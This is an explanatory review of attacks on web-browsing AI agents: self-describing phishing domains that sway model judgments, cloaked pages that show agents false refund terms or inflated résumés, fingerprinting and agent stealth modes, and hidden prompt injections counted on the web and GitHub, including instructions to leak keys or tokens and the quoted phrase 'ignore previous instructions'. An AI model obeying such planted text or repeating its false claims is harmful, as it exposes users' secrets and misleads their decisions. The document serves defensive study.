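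In one setting, "not-phishing" reduced Llama's alerts by 73.4 percentage points compared with the neutral term "daily-record", but slightly increased them compared with "not-archived". Almost all of the apparent effect therefore seems to have come from the form of the phrase rather than from its denial of phishing.

The researchers also varied the wording of the task, the layout of the name, the position of the claim, and whether the prompt supplied the brand and its official domain. They ran every combination twice, which produced 622,080 judgments. In one setting, Llama received both the brand and its official domain, which was enough information to detect that the names didn't match. It raised an alert for 90.2 percent of the control names but only 44.8 percent of the names containing a denial of harm, a fall of 45.3 points before rounding. The most effective term was "not-impersonating",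 which removed the alert in both runs for 59 of the 64 brands. In the same setting, Llama flagged every plain imitation and none of the official domains, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this weakness.

Claims of approval in a domain name could instead increase alerts. When Llama received neither the brand nor its official domain, terms such as "official" and "verified" raised its alert rate from 32.3 to 98.0 percent. These names were all imitations, so the additional alerts were correct. The honest names in the study were all plain official domains, so it doesn't show whether an honest site with "official" in its name would also trigger more alerts.

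In *MalURLBench*, by contrast, friendly phrases helped the attacker, perhaps because many of them had no brand beside them to arouse suspicion. The *ClaimMirage* names already contained a misspelled brand, and the prompt asked about impersonation. The word "official" next to a misspelled brand is a familiar sign of fraud.

The effects varied widely with the model and prompt, so neither headline figure describes models in general. The largest average fall was 89.2 points, for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma without reference information, while denials had almost no effect on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma when it was given the official domain. Splitting the name into labelled parts more than halved the 45.3-point effect for Llama but more than doubled the corresponding effect for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. None of the five models was among the strongest of its time, and a developer would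 have to repeat the comparison with the exact model and prompt in use.

### Recalling a brand's domains and recognising them

A model might do better if it could identify which domains a company owns. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, a June 2026 study by Mashood and Nabeel, tested this with two Gemini and two Claude models on 36 brands that phishers often imitate.

When models were asked to list 50 domains belonging to each brand from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 82 percent correct. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, averaged 54 percent. The models did well on companies with large, well-documented collections of domains, such as Adobe and Amazon, but made up plausible names for companies with few public domains.

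Verifying ownership was much harder. Here the models had to say yes or no when asked whether a given domain belonged to a given brand. The study scores the answers with macro-F1, which builds on two simpler measures. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the brand's own domains that receive a yes. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

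The result is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the 36 brands' F1 scores, so every brand counts equally.

| Model | No tools | Web search | Registration record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

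Without tools, the models scored low because they rejected almost every domain, not because they accepted lookalikes. With all brands pooled, Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.114 and an F1 of 0.20. It correctly rejected 99.5 percent of the domains that the brands didn't own, but also wrongly rejected nearly nine in ten of the domains they did own. An agent that relied on these answers would seldom reach a fake site, but it would reject many genuine ones.

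A plausible reason for the gap between the tasks is that a model listing a brand's domains can choose the ones it remembers best, whereas a model checking ownership has to judge any domain it is given, including obscure ones that the brand registered only to keep them from attackers.

Registration records were decisive because they often name the owner. With both a registration lookup tool and web search, Sonnet 4.5 recognised 1,203 of 1,498 brand-owned domains and wrongly accepted only one of 1,795 others. The comparison favours the records, since the researchers had used the same kind of record to establish who owned many of the domains. The search tool also timed out in up to a quarter of calls in some settings, so a reliable one might have done better.

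### Evidence from outside the name

Software can collect several kinds of evidence about a domain, such as registration records, without relying on its name or the page. Attackers can get around each kind, and each makes some honest sites look suspicious.

| Evidence | What it can show | How an attacker gets round it | Honest sites it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain age | When the current registration began | Registers early and waits, or buys an old name | New businesses and projects |
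| Registration record | The registrant, if public, and the company that sold the name | Enters false details or uses a privacy service | Owners who keep their details private |
| Certificate dates | When somebody first set up https for the name | Obtains a certificate early and leaves the site idle | Newly launched sites, and recently renewed ones if the check looks only at the current certificate |
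| Blocklist | That somebody has reported the domain | Moves to a fresh domain before reports arrive | Hacked sites since repaired, and other users of a shared platform |
| List of official domains | That the organisation uses the domain | Imitates an organisation that isn't listed, or hacks a listed site | The organisation's newer domains and its partners' sites |

**Domain age** is the easiest to check. About 30 percent of the attacker-registered domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data were less than a week old when a scanner first flagged them. But the median was 60 days, so a rule against domains younger than a month would have missed more than half at that point. One in ten was older than 403 days. Some of these domains were younger when the attacks began, because detection takes time. But the researchers treated nearly every domain older than three years as hacked rather than registered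 by attackers, so the count leaves out attackers who waited that long to use a domain.

Most new domains have no known link to abuse. Risky Business' *A tenth of all new domains last year were malicious* reports that the research firm Interisle counted 85 million domains registered in 2025, of which 8.5 million later appeared on blocklists. Interisle thinks the true number may be twice as high, because criminals wait before using new domains. Even then, a rule that rejects new domains would mostly reject ones that nobody has linked to abuse. An expired domain that someone registers again also gets a new creation date, but ITPro notes that reputation systems may still treat it more favourably than a brand-new one.

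**Registration records** performed well in the ownership study, but the test used existing domains whose registrants had no reason to fool a language model. If agents come to rely on the registrant field, an attacker can type "ExampleCorp" into it. Some attackers already falsify their details. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) cites three campaigns that used combinations of street and country that didn't exist. Some honest companies, including Cloudflare, Discord and Pinterest, also withhold their details.

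How reliable a registration record is depends on who checked it. Some registries verify buyers' identities, and some restrict a domain ending to residents of a region or members of a profession. Nosyk and colleagues found 63 percent fewer malicious registrations where restrictions were strict, and about five times as many at registrars that let customers register domains or open accounts automatically. These are statistical associations about the sellers of domains, and many honest customers use the same cheap, automated registrars.

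**Certificate dates** are mainly useful when combined with the domain's age. Public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, so software can look up a domain's first certificate. If a three-year-old domain got its first certificate last week, the site has probably just come into use. This could be a domain that a criminal had been saving, or one that a bakery registered years before building its website. Waiting adds little expense for the criminal, because many registrars offer free certificates.

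**Blocklists** offer more direct evidence, but it arrives late. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in several browsers, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, with an average delay of 4.5 days. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, which used other lists, found a median delay of 16.3 days for domains that attackers had registered and 86 days for hacked ones, whose names and histories look most trustworthy. Phishing domains stayed accessible for another 11.5 days on average after being listed, so checking the lists at the moment of fetching is still worthwhile.

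A listing can also cover too much. More than 4,000 of the malicious domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data ranked among the 500,000 most popular on the web. Blocking such a domain because of one bad page cuts off everything else on it, and Nosyk and colleagues warn of the harm to a hacked site's owner and visitors. Two IP addresses each hosted more than 230,000 of the attackers' domains, but blocking by server would be worse, because most of the busiest addresses belong to Cloudflare, which also carries traffic for many honest sites.

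**A list of official domains** gives the clearest answer when the domain is on it. The comparison is best done by ordinary software rather than a model. In *ClaimMirage*, Llama had the official domain in its prompt, but "not-impersonating" still changed its verdict. Such claims don't affect a comparison of two strings. A complete list is hard to compile because no public register covers all the domains that companies own, and companies keep adding more for products, campaigns and acquisitions. A model can help to draft the list, but at 82 percent precision nearly one entry in five would be wrong. Some of the wrong entries would be invented names that an attacker could register, so someone has to check every entry before the list is used.

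Agents can't be relied on to look for this evidence themselves. Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two of their models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash, to consult other websites while working on a possible scam site, but neither did so in 100 attempts.

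## Pages that show agents something different from what people see

An agent can correctly establish that help.example.com belongs to ExampleCorp and still receive a page that no customer has seen. A web server prepares each reply separately, so it can send different versions of a page to different visitors. This practice is called cloaking, and its purpose is usually to deceive some of those visitors. The Hacker News compares it to an old trick for raising a site's search ranking, in which the owner shows one page to people and another to crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. Phishing sites use cloaking to show security scanners a harmless page and victims a fake login form, while sites that target agents show the harmless page to people.

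### How the server picks a version

Take the refund page that an intruder has altered so that agents read a false 14-day deadline and people read the true 30-day one. The deception works like this:

1. The agent's fetch tool requests the page. The request includes a user-agent header, a line of text in which the client names its software. The server also sees the client's IP address and the way it set up the encrypted connection.
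2. The intruder's script compares these details with those of known agents.
3. If they match, the server returns the 14-day version. Otherwise it returns the 30-day version. Both come from the same address over an equally valid connection.
4. The user later opens the address in a browser. The script finds no match, and the user reads "30 days".

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a version of this attack in which the script also serves the genuine page to known crawlers, such as Google's, and to any visitor it can't identify, so search engines and security scanners find nothing wrong.

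Because of that default, the attacker doesn't need to recognize every agent. If the script misses one, the attacker loses one victim and nobody notices, but a person mistaken for an agent may see the false page and report it. A cautious attacker will therefore serve the false page only when there are strong signs that the visitor is an agent.

### Differences with innocent causes

Most differences between an agent's copy of a page and a person's are unrelated to attacks. ExampleCorp might show prices in the visitor's currency, an order history to logged-in customers, a shorter page on phones, or a notice it posted an hour ago. Automation also changes what a site sends. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) cites a study that automatically revisited pages 30 people had browsed. The automated visits missed tracking by browser traits on 45 percent of the websites where those people had encountered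 it.

Sometimes a site refuses the agent's request instead of returning the page. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), the network company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. A site may block both crawls for training data and fetches on a user's behalf, even though the two are different.

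Some sites deliberately mislead bots to protect themselves. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth feature sends suspected bots to AI-generated decoy pages to waste their resources. An agent working for an honest user could end up on these pages too, and their content would be useless for its task.

A company may also offer agents a simplified page without menus or scripts. If this version has its own public address, anyone can compare it with the ordinary page. The marketing software company Conductor says vendors instead advise companies to serve bots different content at the same address, supposedly so that language models can read complicated sites. Conductor considers this cloaking. Even if the two versions contain the same facts today, customers can't easily check that they still do next month.

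### How easily a site can recognise an agent

To cloak a page against agents, a site has to tell them apart from people. It usually does this by fingerprinting, which identifies software by a combination of traits, such as its headers, screen size and the way it opens a connection.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested this between January and May 2026. They set up nine sites behind various bot defences and sent twelve automated tools to them. Six were agents run by language models, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and six were older tools for downloading pages or controlling a browser. The researchers also visited the sites themselves. They trained a classifier on 1,370 of these visits to identify the visitor.

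In a second study, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each. The pages included small puzzles, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. Thirty people completed the same pages, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier did best when it combined all its evidence, whereas Kang and colleagues' made no errors even with typing, scrolling and mouse movement alone:

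| Evidence used | Accuracy, Fayolle and colleagues | Accuracy, Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | 59.6% | not tested alone |
| Set-up of the encrypted connection | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Request headers | counted under browser traits | 82.0% |
| Browser traits | 93.1% | not tested |
| Timing of requests | not tested | 85.7% |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | not tested | 100% |
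| All of the study's evidence | 99.3% | 100% |

These scores are for naming the particular tool, but an attacker only needs to tell an agent from a person, which is easier. In Kang and colleagues' data, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost identical at the network level, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's from its connection or headers alone. But it rarely confused any of them with a person. The headers from all three showed that they were running Chrome without a visible window, and none included a preferred language, which browsers normally send.

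Both studies have limited human data. Kang and colleagues' participants all used the researchers' own laptop, and Fayolle and colleagues used two Linux machines, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise those computers. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) instead compared seven agents with 56 students using their own computers. Browser traits alone identified visitors less reliably in that study, with an average F1 score of 0.82, partly because three of the agents shared some traits. Behaviour again identified nearly every visitor. The agents filled in text instantly or typed at inhuman speed, and their scrolling jumped from place to place.

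The server can't use a visitor's behaviour to choose the first page, however, because it has to reply before the visitor can type or scroll. It can base that first reply only on the network address, the connection and the headers. It can use browser traits and behaviour later in the visit, so an attacker could show an honest first page followed by a fake claim form.

A site can probably detect a simple fetch tool from its first request. Fayolle and colleagues left out ordinary chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity because these typically fetch pages with bare requests and run no scripts, which makes them "trivial to detect". Full browsing agents, which all three studies examined, are harder to detect.

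### Why hiding often backfires

Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their traits to blend in with human visitors. Fayolle and colleagues' results show how this can go wrong. One agent, Crawl4AI, has a stealth mode that claims an older browser version, invents a referring website and reports a permission setting that isn't part of the standard. Two bot checks admitted the ordinary version but blocked the stealth version, while a third did the reverse. Another agent, Browser Use, switched to data-centre addresses in stealth mode. A reputation service had flagged 98 percent of these addresses for abuse, compared with 2 percent for Browser Use's normal cloud service.

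An agent's disguise has to be consistent, because each false detail can contradict a true one. More thorough disguises can succeed. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent to test bot defences, and it got past them on 89 percent of 80 tasks.

A site can recognise an agent even when the agent passes its bot check. Claude for Chrome, running the Sonnet 4.5 model, passed every defence in Fayolle and colleagues' test, but their classifier still identified it. An attacker who wants to deceive agents has good reason to let them in.

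Honest identification can also make an agent easier to deceive. ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs its requests so that a site can verify who is visiting and decide whether to allow the visit. A cloaking site can use the same signature to identify the agent with certainty and serve it a different page from the one people see.

### What the two demonstrations established

Zychlinski, who works at the software security company JFrog, tested cloaking on a small internal website with documentation for programmers. People saw the documentation, but agents saw a page demanding that they first prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack succeeded when the coding assistant Cursor visited the site with each of three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

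This shows that the parts work together, but Zychlinski doesn't report how many times each model was run or compare the cloaked page with one that shows the demand for the key to every visitor. The agents might have obeyed that page just as readily, so the test doesn't show that cloaking makes an agent easier to fool. Cloaking does make the deception harder for anyone else to discover. The paper proposes remedies, including cleaning page text before the model reads it and scanning the web for cloaked sites, but doesn't test them.

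In October 2025, the security company SPLX used an even simpler method, with a server that checked only the user-agent header (*OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack*). One test site, for an invented designer, showed people an ordinary portfolio and showed AI tools a profile full of made-up failures and ethical violations. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the false profile, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged a problem. The tools presumably had no other account of the invented designer to compare it with, though, so a well-known person or company would be a harder target.

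The second test is more informative because it measured a decision. SPLX put résumés for five invented candidates online and had Atlas score them for a job. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server gave AI tools a version with grander titles and added claims of leadership. She came first with 88 points out of 100. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people see, she came last with 26. The other four scores were identical in both rounds, so the inflated résumé very probably caused the change, even though the model read the résumés as web pages in one round and as downloaded files in the other. SPLX reports only one set of scores per round, so it isn't clear how much they would vary between runs.

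The cloaked résumé contained no hidden instructions, and a recruiter who believed it might also have ranked Carter first. A better model wouldn't necessarily help, because the ranking was reasonable given what the model had read. A recruiter can read a lie on an ordinary résumé and ask about it, but a recruiter who opens the cloaked page sees only the honest version.

### How common cloaking is

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often websites cloak against agents. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for text written to manipulate AI systems, but they worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public collection of pages gathered by a conventional crawler. They acknowledge that a site targeting only particular agents could have shown the crawler a harmless page.

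Their follow-up shows why measurement is difficult. In January 2026 they used an automated browser to revisit pages whose visible or hidden body text had contained such instructions, and in about 34 percent of cases the instructions were gone. The owners might have removed them, or the sites might have sent the automated browser a different version. To find out which, the researchers had to reload pages in an ordinary browser window and check by hand, which isn't practical for a billion addresses.

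The demonstrations therefore show that cloaking takes little effort and can work, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to encounter it.

### Fetching the page twice

The most direct check is to request the same address under two identities and compare the results. *PhishParrot* (2025) applies this idea to phishing sites that hide from security scanners. It uses a language model to choose the headers, location and network provider most likely to make a suspicious site show its real page, then visits the site under that identity.

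For the refund page, software could fetch once as the agent normally does and twice as an ordinary browser on a home connection. The two browser fetches show how much the page varies for everyone. All three should come from the same country, because a company's refund period may really differ between countries. The results might look like this:

| Part of the page | Agent's fetch | First browser fetch | Second browser fetch |
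|---|---|---|---|
| Refund period | 14 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Claim form | on example.com | on example.com | on example.com |
| Advertisement | none | toasters | blenders |
| Menu | missing | present | present |

The advertisement is harmless, since it changes even between the two browser fetches. The missing menu depends on who requests the page, but it doesn't affect the claim and is consistent with a simplified page for agents. The refund period also depends on who requests the page, and it determines whether a customer whose kettle broke three weeks ago can claim. The agent should stop, show the user both versions and leave the claim open until someone has confirmed the deadline.

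Comparing the whole text would raise an alarm on nearly every page. It makes more sense to compare the details the task depends on, such as deadlines, prices, account numbers and the domains of forms. Ordinary software can do much of this. A language model would have to read the suspect page to make the comparison, and the page could influence it.

Matching copies of a page fetched under two identities don't rule out deception. If the second identity is a poor disguise, the server may identify both visits as automated and send the false page twice. It may also detect two requests for the same page within seconds and send the genuine page both times, or send the false page to only one agent in a hundred. The copies will also match if an intruder has changed the page for everyone.

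A second fetch can't easily reproduce a page behind the user's login, and some links work only once. Posing as a person may also break the rules of a site that has asked bots to identify themselves. The easiest check is often for the agent to quote the exact sentence it relied on and link to the page, so the user can look for that sentence in a browser.

### Archived copies and fixed hashes

An archived copy can replace the second fetch, and one is often available. Khodayari and colleagues looked up their affected pages from Common Crawl in the Internet Archive. They found copies from about three months earlier for 95 percent of the pages and from a year earlier for 89 percent. Most of the missing pages were new or short-lived.

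But an old copy can't confirm today's deadline, because ExampleCorp may have changed its rules since. An archive also collects pages with its own automated crawler. Under Zychlinski's scheme, that crawler would get the genuine page, so the copy would be useful. A less careful attacker might send the false page to every automated visitor, and the archived copy would then appear to confirm it. A search engine's stored copy has the same weakness. A copy saved earlier by the agent's own fetch tool is even less reliable, since the server may have recognised the tool then too.

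For files that shouldn't change, a hash is a much more reliable check. It is a short value that software calculates from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same value. Suppose ExampleCorp publishes its 2026 refund terms as a PDF, and an agent's operator reviews the file and records its hash. If a later download has "14 days" where the original had "30 days", its hash won't match, however the server chose which file to send.

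The operator has to get the recorded hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the agent takes both the file and its hash from the same page, a cloaking server can supply a false file with a matching hash. Hashes suit software packages, published documents and other files that someone has already checked. They don't work for ordinary web pages, because a new advertisement or a changed date alters the hash just as a false deadline does.

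### What a publisher's signature proves

A digital signature can cover content that changes. ExampleCorp would sign each new version of its refund rules with a private key, and an agent's software would check the signature with the matching public key. Unlike the protection on a connection, the signature stays with the text. If ExampleCorp kept the private key off its web server, the intruder could still change the page but couldn't sign the 14-day version, so the agent's software would reject it without a second fetch.

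This works only if the agent's software requires a signature and already has the right public key, since the stranger who runs example-refunds.test can sign a page with a different key. The intruder could also replay an old page that ExampleCorp signed, perhaps from a year when the period was 14 days, so the signed text needs to include an address and an expiry date. Few web pages carry such signatures today, so an agent that rejected every unsigned page could read very little of the web.

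A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed this exact text, not that the text is true. ExampleCorp could validly sign a page that misstates its customers' legal rights. It could also sign two current versions, one showing agents 14 days and the other showing people 30 days, and both would pass the check. Signatures therefore protect against an intruder or a dishonest middleman, but not against a publisher who does the cloaking. To catch the publisher, someone still has to compare what different visitors received, although two conflicting signed pages would make the deception hard to deny.

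## Instructions hidden in fetched pages

An agent and a person can read different things on the same page even if the site doesn't cloak it. The server can send everyone the same file, but a browser displays only part of it, and a fetch tool may pass other parts to the model.

### How a page becomes text

A web page arrives as HTML, text with tags that mark headings, paragraphs, links and images. A browser applies style rules that set each element's size, colour and position, runs the page's scripts and draws the result on the screen. Many fetch tools skip the drawing and give the model either the text without the tags or the original HTML. Some agents instead read the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single box for entering a weight takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines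 of this outline.

Suppose ExampleCorp's refund page has the parts listed below. Tools differ, so the last two columns describe typical behaviour.

| Part of the page | Person with a browser | Agent given plain text | Agent given full HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule in a paragraph | Sees it | Gets it | Gets it |
| White text one pixel high | Sees nothing | Gets it as an ordinary sentence | Gets it, often with its styling |
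| Note left in the code for programmers (an HTML comment) | Sees nothing | Usually doesn't get it | Gets it |
| Description in the page's metadata | Sees it only in search results and link previews | Depends on the tool | Gets it |
| Image description | Normally needs a screen reader to get it | Depends on the tool | Gets it |
| Customer's comment | Sees it in a box under a name | Gets it as another paragraph | Gets it with tags that may identify it |
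| Notice added by a script | Sees it | Misses it unless the tool runs scripts | May get only the code |

As the last row shows, people can also see things that agents miss. If ExampleCorp used a script to announce a longer refund period, an agent might report the old one even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

Most hidden text has a legitimate purpose. Site owners use it to describe their pages to search engines and to describe images for people who can't see them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) found hidden text in 3.4 percent of 142.7 million items on GitHub, even after excluding the markers that automated tools leave. Almost none of it addressed an AI system, so a tool that treated all hidden text as hostile would raise constant false alarms.

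The text a model reads from a document can also differ from what a person sees. According to *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), common PDF tools extract a file's text layer without checking whether a person could see it. A PDF can also map its characters so that the extracted text differs from the text displayed on the page. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) found 31 ways for text extracted from Office files to differ from what people see. Five attacks built on such differences misled all eight assistants tested, and none of the attacks contained an instruction.

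### What plain text leaves out

Converting a page to plain text can remove the signs that somebody hid a passage. White text on a white background, for example, becomes as prominent as the text around it.

Khodayari and colleagues tested how a page's format affects whether models follow injected instructions. They took 100 web pages, each containing a different injected instruction, and had 13 models summarise every page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 3.9 percent of runs on plain text, 1.1 percent on HTML, 1.1 percent on an outline of the rendered page, and 0.2 percent on the raw server response, which also includes technical headers. The researchers attribute the lower rates to clues in the richer formats that a passage is hidden.

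Part of the difference arises because about a fifth of the HTML runs failed when the page was too long for the model. Excluding those runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4 percent. The comparison may even understate the risk of plain text. Stripping the tags also removes headers and HTML comments, so some of the 100 instructions presumably never reached the models in that format.

Converting the page to plain text also removes the box and the name that set a customer's comment apart, so a comment claiming that refunds now close after 14 days can read like ExampleCorp's own rule, even if the customer hid nothing.

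Software can detect some of these differences by loading a page in a browser and saving both its full source and its visible text, as *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) did. Passing only the visible text to the model would remove most hidden instructions, but it would also remove useful image descriptions and keep the customer's comment.

### What people hide on the open web

In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues published the largest count of prompt injections in web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, for 3,963 phrases typical of such injections. They reviewed the 27,860 matches, many in groups, and discarded tutorials and articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight affected pages per million.

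Site operators wrote 81 percent of these injections. Another 18 percent were in material that others had placed on a site, such as job advertisements, and under 2 percent were in user comments. But those comments were spread over 81 of the 285 affected hosts, or more than a quarter.

To study the injections' form and purpose, the researchers added examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. More than half, 7,887, were in response headers, which a server sends before the page and a browser doesn't display. An agent whose fetch tool returns only the page's text never receives these injections. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, 1,996 in structured data meant mainly for search engines, 675 in comments in the code and 221 in metadata.

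When the researchers reopened the pages with injections in ordinary elements, they classed 2,703 of these injections as invisible and 236 as visible. Most of the rest were no longer on the pages. The most common way of hiding text was low contrast with the background. However, the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast was below the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend, so the count includes some pale but legible text.

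The purposes overlap, and many injections appear under more than one heading:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this page |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a set phrase in a job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Do some unrelated task |
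| Promoting a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secret keys |

About 10 percent were therefore self-promotion, and 27 percent were attempts to protect content or personal data, many of them protests against scraping. The 27 percent probably understates the protests. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had injections under both of the first two headings, which suggests that much of the disruption is also aimed at scrapers. But the number of hosts is a poor guide to the number of protesters, because 1,018 of the hosts use a single template that asks for the same text to be repeated forever.

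The study has no category for pranks, and one would be hard to create because a request to print "cabbage" five million times could be a joke, a protest or both. Google's own scan of Common Crawl, *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), did include a category for harmless pranks and found many, including hidden text telling assistants to change their tone. It also found site owners asking AI tools to add helpful context to their summaries. Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but not how many injections fell into each category, so the absolute size of the increase is unclear.

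54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint think shared templates point to organised tools. The templates may also be shared because people copy wording they have seen elsewhere. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already had an injection in that copy.

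Of the injections, 99 percent tried to replace the AI system's task with another. That figure partly reflects the search method, which looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and would have missed a page that simply stated a false refund period.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes protest services that feed AI crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. Of the code samples checked from one service, 66.5 percent contained invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6 percent passed a standard filter for AI training data, almost the same share as for real code. The services target model training, but an agent that fetched such a page for a user would get the same errors.

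### A later count on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo's November 2026 count covers bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, mostly posted between August 2025 and September 2026. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. In one case, maintainers of Google's Gemini CLI saw an ordinary bug report, but it contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's AI agent to copy an access token to a place where it could leak.

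The researchers found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to AI systems, about 16 per million items. They compare this with 13 per million on the open web, but that figure includes the extra examples from Censys and Shodan, and the rate for Common Crawl alone is about 10 per million. The methods also differ, since Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text regardless of its wording.

Only 43 of the passages were attacks, or about one per 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the passages were messages from projects to their own agents, for instance to stop two agents from taking the same job. Others set the language of AI reviews or told contributors' agents not to fill in a section reserved for people. In new bug reports and code changes, the rate of hidden passages rose from 7.0 per million in June 2026 to 15.4 per million in September, but attacks showed no clear trend.

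The attacks were rare, but more than half addressed a particular agent that the project ran. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's set-up first. On November 10, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small model carried out eight of them and the others carried out none. Removing HTML comments stopped all eight, but on GitHub it would also remove the messages that projects send their own agents.

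### Monperrus's eleven-day test

From April 12 to 23, 2026, the software researcher Martin Monperrus tried to find out whether agents visiting his own website followed hidden instructions, which counting the instructions doesn't show. He published the results in *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026).

His pages carried one of three prompts, chosen at random, in white text one pixel high. Each was an instruction for the visiting agent to request a logging address and include a code for the prompt and the agent's name. One prompt imitated the formats that AI systems use for tool calls. Another was a plain English statement that agents should query the address to get the author's full profile. The third was made to look like a system reminder.

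The server logged 59 requests, 11 of which came from setting up the test. Of the 48 outside requests, 11 included a prompt's code (one of Monperrus's tables gives 10), which he counts as partial confirmation. Three of these contained the code from the tool-call prompt, two the code from the plain English prompt and six the code from the system reminder. None of the requests contained both a code and a real agent name, which would have been full confirmation.

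OpenAI's crawler GPTBot sent four of the partial confirmations and Baidu's crawler sent three. The rest apparently came from a client that identified itself as Firefox, which could have been a curious person reading the page's source. GPTBot may have simply picked the address out of the page, since crawlers collect addresses to visit later and can do so without understanding the surrounding sentence. Its requests fit this explanation because they left the agent's name blank or sent the prompt's placeholder unchanged. Monperrus concludes instead that GPTBot "executed" all three prompts, but he uses the simpler explanation for visits by Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, because some of its requests included stray punctuation from the prompt.

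A page with the same hidden address but no instruction would have helped to show whether visitors were obeying the instruction, because visits from that page couldn't have been obedience. The missing names don't settle the question, because agents can act on an injected request without identifying their model. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), agents attacking a decoy server sent data in response to such a request 27 times across 30 runs, but always left their model's name blank or gave a false one.

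One request from Baidu's crawler gave the name "claude" without a prompt code. Monperrus suggests that the crawler may run on Claude, but a single request is weak evidence, and any client can identify itself as Baidu's crawler.

The test shows that crawlers will request an address hidden in invisible text, and the first did so within three days. It can't show how often agents obey such text, because nobody knows how many agents read the pages. The test also ended earlier than Monperrus intended, because an unknown person reported the hidden text to his hosting provider as a policy violation.

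### False beliefs, obeyed instructions and biased recommendations

Hidden or planted text can affect an agent in three ways. The agent might repeat as fact a claim on the refund page that refunds close after 14 days. It might follow an instruction to send the user's order history to a stranger. Or it might recommend a claims service that keeps half of every refund, because several pages praise that service.

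Only the order-history example needs an instruction. *Attacks by Content* (2025) uses its title to name attacks that rely on false information rather than instructions, and illustrates the difference with a bitcoin theft. One page contains an order to send bitcoin to a wallet. Another contains a claim that anyone who does so will get free flights for life, which leaves the agent to draw its own conclusion.

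Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches by hiding either an instruction or a false third-person statement in the same invisible parts of a page. Across 13 models, the instructions got the attacker's product recommended an average of 0.3 percent of the time, and the statements 2.4 percent. Most of that difference comes from Gemini 3 Flash, for which the rates were 2.3 and 18.2 percent. Visible falsehoods worked much more often, averaging 14.2 percent when a single page posed as an authority and 24.8 percent when several apparently independent pages agreed with each other.

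Models also give more weight to false claims that look precise. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), adding impossible statistics to a source's claim increased its influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did. Even a single false source can mislead an agent. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) planted plausible false claims in an artificial internet where several other articles supported the truth, and found that agents often failed to search for and compare the conflicting evidence.

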